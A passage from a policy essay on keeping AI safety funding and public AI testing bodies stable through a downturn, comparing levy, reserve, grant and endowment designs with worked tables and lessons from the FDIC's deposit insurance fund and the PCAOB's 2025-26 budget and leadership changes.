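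Selling everything at $100 would have avoided the loss, but if the price had doubled instead, the evaluator would have missed $80 million in gains. The mission-hedging argument for holding such shares therefore has some merit. Founders and staff often can't sell immediately, because companies commonly bar them from selling for several months after a public offering.

Finding good uses for the money can take longer still. By one estimate from spring 2026, only 30 to 60 people worldwide were seriously evaluating AI safety grants. A sudden increase in donations would probably sit in charitable funds for a while, and its value would depend on the share price until the funds sold the shares.

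A large foundation can withstand a financial loss better than a small grantee can, but not indefinitely. Karnofsky calculated that a fund earning 5% a year after inflation could spend about 8% of its initial capital every year for 20 years. If it lost half its capital at the start and kept its grants the same, the money would run out in less than eight years.

Jeff Kaufman, who works at the biosecurity group SecureBio and has written about the expected wave of donations, told Transformer that Anthropic money would differ from FTX's because employees earned their shares legitimately. Nobody would claw back their donations, he said, even if the whole industry collapsed. I think that's right in nearly every case, with unusual exceptions such as a donor who had borrowed heavily against the shares and was already insolvent when making the gift. But this applies only to money that has reached a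 charity. Unsold shares, which make up most of what Anthropic's founders have promised, could still lose their value.

### How grantees can prepare

Kaufman has also argued that if a lot of money is about to arrive, a dollar given now does more good than one given later. That makes sense as long as the money comes. If donors and charities spend their savings in expectation of a windfall and share prices then crash, they will enter the slump with smaller reserves.

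The FTX episode gives a rough idea of how large a reserve a group needs. Three months' spending would have covered Open Philanthropy's pause but wouldn't have helped much if the group then fell below the new funding bar. Lightcone's trouble lasted most of 2023, so a reserve closer to a year's spending seems prudent, held in cash or government bonds because AI shares would fall at the same time as the donors' fortunes. It is hard to know how many groups have this much, since American nonprofits' tax filings usually appear long after the year they cover.

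One commenter on *The funding conversation we left unfinished* suggested that groups disclose how much of their income comes from people with large AI holdings, and that many cap it. Groups doing especially sensitive work could also ask for longer grants, with independent protection in case a donor refuses to renew.

An organisation would need a much smaller reserve if it capped the share of its budget that came from AI-rich donors. In early 2025 many AI safety organisations were getting around 80% of their budgets from Open Philanthropy. Suppose an evaluator that spends $10 million a year gets 80% of it from AI-rich donors, and those donors halve their giving. It loses $4 million a year and needs $6 million in reserve to carry on unchanged for 18 months. With a cap of 25%, it would lose $1.25 million a year and need less than $2 million. But it would have to raise the other 75% elsewhere,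 and a group that couldn't would be smaller from the start.

Some donors dislike reserves. Another commenter in the same discussion would be "furious" to find a charity investing donations to spend years later. A reserve of one year's running costs is much more modest, but a group would still be wise to tell its donors what the money is for.

Reserves also failed in one way in 2022, because a group that had saved its FTX grant still had the money when the estate's lawyers asked for it back, while a group that had spent it often had little to return. A reserve built from several donors' money would have been safer. It would also be more useful in an AI stall, when the likelier problem is a donor who can no longer afford the next grant.

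## Funding designs compared in a worked boom and bust

A nonprofit has to build its reserve from donations, but a legislature can design a public testing body's funding to hold up in a slump. It could, for example, require the body to save part of a levy in good years, or charge companies based on their average revenue over several years. An invented boom and bust lets us compare such designs year by year.

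### Five designs over six years

Suppose the AI industry's revenue over six years is $10 billion, $15 billion, $20 billion, $10 billion, $8 billion and $10 billion. A 1% levy would raise $100 million in the first year, about what AISI and CAISSI cost together.

The simplest design spends the 1% levy in the year it comes in. The testers get 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 1.0, 0.8 and 1.0, so their budget falls by 60% between year three and year five.

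Another option is to charge 1% of the industry's average revenue over the past three years. In year three the average is (100 + 150 + 200) ÷ 3 = 150, so the levy raises 1.5. It raises 1.5 again in year four, even though revenue has halved, because (150 + 200 + 100) ÷ 3 is also 150. By year six the average is (100 + 80 + 100) ÷ 3 = 93, so the testers get 0.93, which is 38% less than in year four. Their budget reaches its low a year after industry revenue does.

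A reserve fund keeps the simple levy but caps spending at 1.2 and saves the surplus. Each year,

new reserve = old reserve + levy − spending

so the testers have 0 + 1.5 − 1.2 = 0.3 at the end of year two and 0.3 + 2.0 − 1.2 = 1.1 at the end of year three. They take out 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2 over the next three years, which leaves 0.3. Spending stays at 1.2 throughout the bust.

Taxpayers could instead pay a fixed grant of 1.2 a year, or the legislature could provide an endowment of 30, from which the testers would spend 4% a year, also 1.2. The endowment column below assumes that the fund loses 30% at the start of year four and doesn't recover, and that managers base spending on its average value over three years. The averaged levy assumes that revenue was 100 in the years before the boom.

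| Year | Industry revenue | Levy spent at once | Levy on three-year average | Levy with a reserve | Reserve at year's end | Fixed grant | Endowment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 150 | 1.50 | 1.17 | 1.20 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 200 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.20 | 1.10 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.20 | 0.90 | 1.20 | 1.08 |
| 5 | 80 | 0.80 | 1.27 | 1.20 | 0.50 | 1.20 | 0.96 |
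| 6 | 100 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.20 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.84 |
| Fall from peak | 60% | 60% | 38% | None | | None | 30% |

All three levies collect 7.3 or 7.4 over the six years, so smoothing hardly changes what the industry pays in total. Averaging does change the timing, with companies paying 0.75% of revenue in year three (1.5 on 200) and 1.6% in year five (1.27 on 80). They would certainly ask for relief in year five, and a bankrupt developer couldn't pay a bill based on what it earned two years earlier. The reserve design charges 1% every year, which is easier to defend.

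But the reserve design limits the testers' budget to 1.2 in year three, when the industry has doubled and companies are probably releasing the most models. It also works in this example partly because the cap is close to the levy's average yield of 1.22 a year, which nobody could have known in year two. With a cap of 1.4, the testers would save less and run out of savings in year five, and their budget would be back to 1.0 by year six.

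### Inflation, renewal dates and AI shares

The fixed grant looks best only because the table ignores inflation. If prices rise by 3% a year, the grant's 1.2 in year six buys what 1.04 bought in year one. At 5%, it buys what 0.94 did, which is about what the averaged levy provides at its lowest. Linking the grant to consumer prices would help, though testers' salaries depend more on what AI companies pay.

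A five-year grant that starts in year one runs out at the end of year five, when revenue is at its lowest and the government has many other claims on its money. Legislators could avoid this by renewing the grant two years early, which in this example would be near the peak of the boom.

An endowment of 30 is more than four times what the levy raises in six years, so the money would have to come from somewhere else. If AI companies donated shares to the government, as in the proposal for a Public Wealth Fund, the government might use some of them to endow the testers. But if the shares rose and fell with industry revenue and the testers spent 4% of the shares' current value, the budget would fall from 2.4 in year three to 0.96 in year five, the same 60% drop as with the simple levy. The testers would also own part of the companies they were testing.

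### Building the reserve in time

A reserve is little use if the bust comes early. Without year three, revenue is 100, 150, 100, 80 and 100. The testers have then saved only 0.3 when the bust begins, and their spending falls 25%, from 1.2 to a low of 0.9.

The United States entered the 2008 financial crisis with too little money in its deposit insurance fund. Banks pay into this fund, and the FDIC uses it to insure savers' deposits. The FDIC measures the fund by its reserve ratio, the balance as a share of all insured deposits. From 1996 to 2006, the law barred the FDIC from charging sound, well-run banks as long as the ratio was at least 1.25%. According to *Deposit Insurance*, a chapter of the FDIC's history of the crisis, at least 90% of banks paid nothing at any given time in those ten years, although the industry was prospering. Deposits grew faster than the fund, and the ratio fell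 from 1.33% to 1.21%.

Congress changed the law in 2006 so that the FDIC would build up the fund in good times and not have to raise premiums sharply in bad ones. Every bank faced a charge from 2007, but banks that had helped rebuild the fund in the 1990s received credits they could use instead of paying. The FDIC also had to start returning money to banks if the ratio rose above 1.35%. No bank had failed in 2005 or 2006, which probably weakened the case for a bigger fund. At the end of 2007 the ratio was 1.22%, almost unchanged.

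Twenty-five banks failed in 2008 and 140 in 2009. The fund's balance fell from $52.8 billion in March 2008 to minus $20.9 billion at the end of 2009. The FDIC still had cash, because the balance subtracts the expected cost of failures that haven't happened yet. But it had to charge banks more during the crisis, which the 2006 law was meant to prevent. It raised premiums at the start of 2009 and collected an extra $5.5 billion that September, although banks had lost a combined $3.7 billion in the second quarter.

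By then the FDIC expected to run short of cash in early 2010. It made banks pay about three years' premiums in advance, which brought in $45.7 billion on 30 December 2009. Banks could spread the cost over the three years in their accounts, so the payment didn't immediately reduce their profits or capital. Their trade associations supported the prepayment. The FDIC could have borrowed from the Treasury instead, but it wanted the industry to keep paying for the fund directly. The FDIC had enough cash for the rest of the crisis.

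The FDIC later used losses from 1950 to 2010 to work out how big the fund should have been. To stay positive with steady premiums, the fund would have needed a reserve ratio above 2% before each of the two banking crises in that period. At 2%, it would have held about $89 billion in March 2008, $36 billion more than it did, which would have more than covered its deficit at the end of 2009. Congress removed the ceiling on the fund in 2010, and the FDIC made 2% its long-term target. The FDIC also suspended rebates and now lowers premiums in steps as the fund grows.

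AI companies would have the same reason as banks to ask for money back during a boom. If the law in the example had limited the reserve to 0.3, companies would have received a rebate of 0.8 in year three, and the testers' budget would have fallen to 0.9 in year five.

On the other hand, testers need a much smaller reserve than a deposit insurer, because their costs don't multiply when companies fail. The bust in the example uses up only 0.8, or eight months' spending. Prepayment could also help, but only if companies have cash. Banks did in 2009, when they held 8% of their assets in cash and similar balances, compared with an average of 5% from 2003 to 2007. Google could probably pay three years' testing fees in advance, but a developer close to bankruptcy could not.

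### Who controls the money

A legislature can take the money in a reserve, even a full one. The SEC had a reserve fund that could hold up to $100 million, and it often spent the money on technology. The Congressional Research Service's *P.L. 119-21, the FY2025 Reconciliation Law, Title III* (2025) describes how a tax and spending law closed the fund in July 2025 and moved the remaining money to the Treasury. The fund had held $56 million in September 2024.

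The same law cut the budget ceiling of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which gets its money from the Federal Reserve under a formula, without a yearly vote. Congress changed the formula, lowering the 2025 ceiling from about $823 million to $446 million. The House bill would also have let the bureau keep only $12 million of unspent money in its main fund, according to the Congressional Research Service's *P.L. 119-21, the FY2025 Reconciliation Law, Provisions Related to CFPB Funding*.

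If a government took the 1.1 that the testers had saved by the end of year three, the testers would have 1.0, 0.8 and 1.0 to spend in the bust. That is the same as under the simple levy, but they would have spent 1.1 less during the boom.

The levy that funds the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) looks close to ideal for AI testing. Congress created the board in 2002, after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, to inspect the firms that audit public companies. Its money comes mainly from a fee on public companies and stockbrokers, so the audit firms it inspects don't pay most of its costs. The SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026) explains that the board first decides how much it needs, then divides that amount among the payers. The SEC must approve both the budget and the fee. A fall in share prices doesn't reduce the total, and Congress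 doesn't vote on it each year.

The board's troubles in 2025 began in May, when the House voted to abolish it, give its work to the SEC within a year and stop the SEC from collecting the levy. Flook (2025) reported in *PCAOB Elimination Plan Flies Into ‘Byrd Rule’ Wall in Senate* that the SEC had set aside up to $100 million for the extra work, a quarter of the board's budget. A Senate draft would also have kept the SEC from raising its own fees to pay for that work, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate GOP Plan Erases Audit Board, Curbs SEC Oversight Fees* (2025). The levy survived because the Senate's parliamentarian ruled on 19 June that the plan didn't belong in a budget bill, so it needed 60 votes instead of a simple majority.

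The next month the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, fired the board's chair, Erica Williams. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* counted 28 auditing cases that the board completed in 2025 before Williams left on 22 July, and five in the rest of the year. The number of cases completed per month fell by more than three-quarters. Ho (2026), in *Audit Enforcement Actions Fall Sharply in 2025*, reported that 98% of the year's penalties came before Williams left.

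The change of chair may not explain the whole drop. That autumn's government shutdown held up both regulators, and the board might have hurried to finish cases before Williams left. Atkins also had a policy reason to bring fewer cases at the SEC, since he wanted it to concentrate on fraud and serious harm to investors instead of technical violations.

The board's budget fell much less than its enforcement. The PCAOB's *Statement in Support of the Board’s 2026 Budget* gives a total of $362.1 million, down 9.4%, and a planned staff cut from 864 to 817. The board was already spending less than its 2025 budget allowed, so the cut from actual spending was only 3.7%. The fee fell by 18.4%. King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026) quotes Atkins as saying that the fee "functions as a tax" on public companies. The White House budget office applies the automatic limits on federal spending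 to the board, which had to hold back $20.6 million in 2026 although the money came from companies.

In January 2026 the SEC named four new members of the PCAOB's five-seat board, including a new chair. JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* pointed out that such changes are normal after an election. In May the board was considering deep cuts to its inspection staff, according to a Financial Times report quoted in Going Concern's *Friday Footnotes* (2026). In August it planned to close its investor advocate's office, according to Cohn's *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (2026). In September CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) argued that there was reason to suspect pressure on inspectors to overlook problems at the largest audit firms.

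That last claim is a critic's suspicion, and the board has also been adding some work. The PCAOB's *All Updates and News Releases* (2026) lists five new specialised enforcement units and a proposal for permanent inspections of stockbrokers' auditors, both from November. Umesh (2026) reported in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* that the budget still needed the SEC's approval. It would be about 12% below the 2025 budget.

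A 12% fall over two years is mild compared with what the simple levy would do to AI testers in a bust, so the PCAOB's funding design has worked fairly well at raising money. But it did not protect the chair or keep enforcement going, because the SEC controls the board's leadership as well as its budget. An AI testing body with the same kind of levy would still need the protections that supporters of insulated budgets propose, especially a fixed term for the director and a right to publish.

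### Splitting the sources

Combining tax money with a levy would limit the damage if one source failed. Suppose taxpayers provide a fixed 0.6 a year, companies pay a levy of 0.5%, and spending is again capped at 1.2. If nothing goes wrong, the testers spend 1.1 in the first year and 1.2 in each later year, and finish with 0.15 in reserve.

| What goes wrong | Lowest budget in the bust, levy alone with a reserve | Lowest budget in the bust, half grant and half levy |
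|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| The bust comes a year early | 0.90 | 1.05 |
| The government takes the reserve after year three | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The mixture halves the fall in both bad cases. It also protects the testers if the legislature refuses to renew the grant, because they would still have the levy and any savings. But taxpayers and companies can each use the other's contribution as an excuse to pay less. A law could prevent some of this by fixing the two shares for several years.

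### The cost of losing a team

The case for steady funding rests mostly on the cost of replacing staff. Suppose a new tester on full pay does half as much useful work in the first year as an experienced one. An institute that dismisses a tester and hires a replacement a year later saves a year's salary, but wastes half a year's salary while the replacement learns the job. If it hires the replacement after six months, it saves nothing overall. This calculation leaves out redundancy pay, recruitment costs and the time that experienced colleagues spend teaching.

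The same assumption changes how the levies compare in the six-year example. In the table, one unit of work is the amount experienced testers do for one unit of money, and the whole budget is assumed to go on staff.

| Design | Money spent | Useful work done | Work lost to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy spent at once | 7.3 | 6.7 | 8% |
| Levy on three-year average | 7.4 | 7.1 | 3% |
| Levy with a reserve | 7.0 | 6.9 | 1% |

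The reserve design funds more work than the simple levy, with less money. The averaged levy funds slightly more still, because it has spent everything it raised, while the reserve design has 0.3 left. The gap between the simple levy and the other two would widen in the next boom. If revenue rose from 100 back to 200, testers on the simple levy would have to double their staff in a year, and a quarter of the new budget would go on training.

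Half a year of lost work is probably an optimistic estimate. The Federation of American Scientists allows 18 months for its proposed centre to reach full strength, and new bank examiners at the Office of Thrift Supervision needed several years of training. Some people take much longer to replace. The PCAOB's chief auditor, Barbara Vanich, left in July 2026 after more than 17 years there (PCAOB, 2026).

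An institute can also lose agreements that took years to negotiate. Flook reported that critics of the plan to abolish the PCAOB worried about this, because the SEC would have had to renegotiate dozens of deals that let American inspectors examine auditors abroad, including in China. AI testers similarly rely on voluntary agreements with developers. A company that had agreed to give AISI early access might give a successor body less access, particularly if the people it trusted had left.

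### What to protect first

If money runs short, an institute has to choose what to cut. Salaries take up about 75% of the PCAOB's budget, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move*. If an AI testing body had the same split, a 25% cut would equal everything it spends on computing, buildings and other non-salary items, so it would have to lose some staff.

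The PCAOB's choices give some idea of what happens without a plan. It promised to keep up the annual and triennial inspections the law requires. Gunderson Dettmer's *'A New Day at the PCAOB'* put the 2026 cuts at $6 million for inspections and $4 million for enforcement. Enforcement has a much smaller budget, and Ho gave its cut as 15%, compared with 9.4% for the whole board. Legal duties seem to have protected inspections more than the work of acting on their findings. The new leaders also wanted less enforcement, so the budget alone doesn't explain the difference.

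The sensible order for AI testing functions depends on how much harm a gap in each would do and how long each would take to restore. The ratings below are judgements that assume a stall of about two years.

| Function | Harm if it stops | Time to restore | When to cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced testers with security clearances | High, because the other work depends on them | Years | Last |
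| Tests of new frontier models | High | Months, if the testers have stayed | Last |
| Reporting flaws and checking that companies fix them | High | Months | Last |
| Tests of open-weight models and existing safeguards | High, and probably rising during a stall | Months | Late |
| Writing harder tests | Low at first, high when investment returns | A year or more | Late |
| Rented computing power | Moderate | Weeks | Early |
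| Conferences, promotion and general advice to industry | Low | Weeks | First |

A stall is a good time to write harder tests, because testers with fewer new models to examine can prepare for the next ones. This work is also the most tempting to cut too soon, because nobody outside the institute would notice for a year or two. Computing is a better place to save. Chip rental prices may fall in a slump, so the institute could run nearly as many tests for less money, unless scarce electricity had caused the stall.

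Managers under pressure often begin with a hiring freeze, as Britain's Civil Aviation Authority did in 2020. A freeze avoids dismissals, but it cuts whichever jobs become vacant. The first people to leave may well have the best offers elsewhere, and a team of 20 or 30 could lose its only specialist in biological threats. An institute that had agreed its priorities in advance could exempt such posts from the freeze and pay for replacements by cancelling a conference or renting fewer chips.
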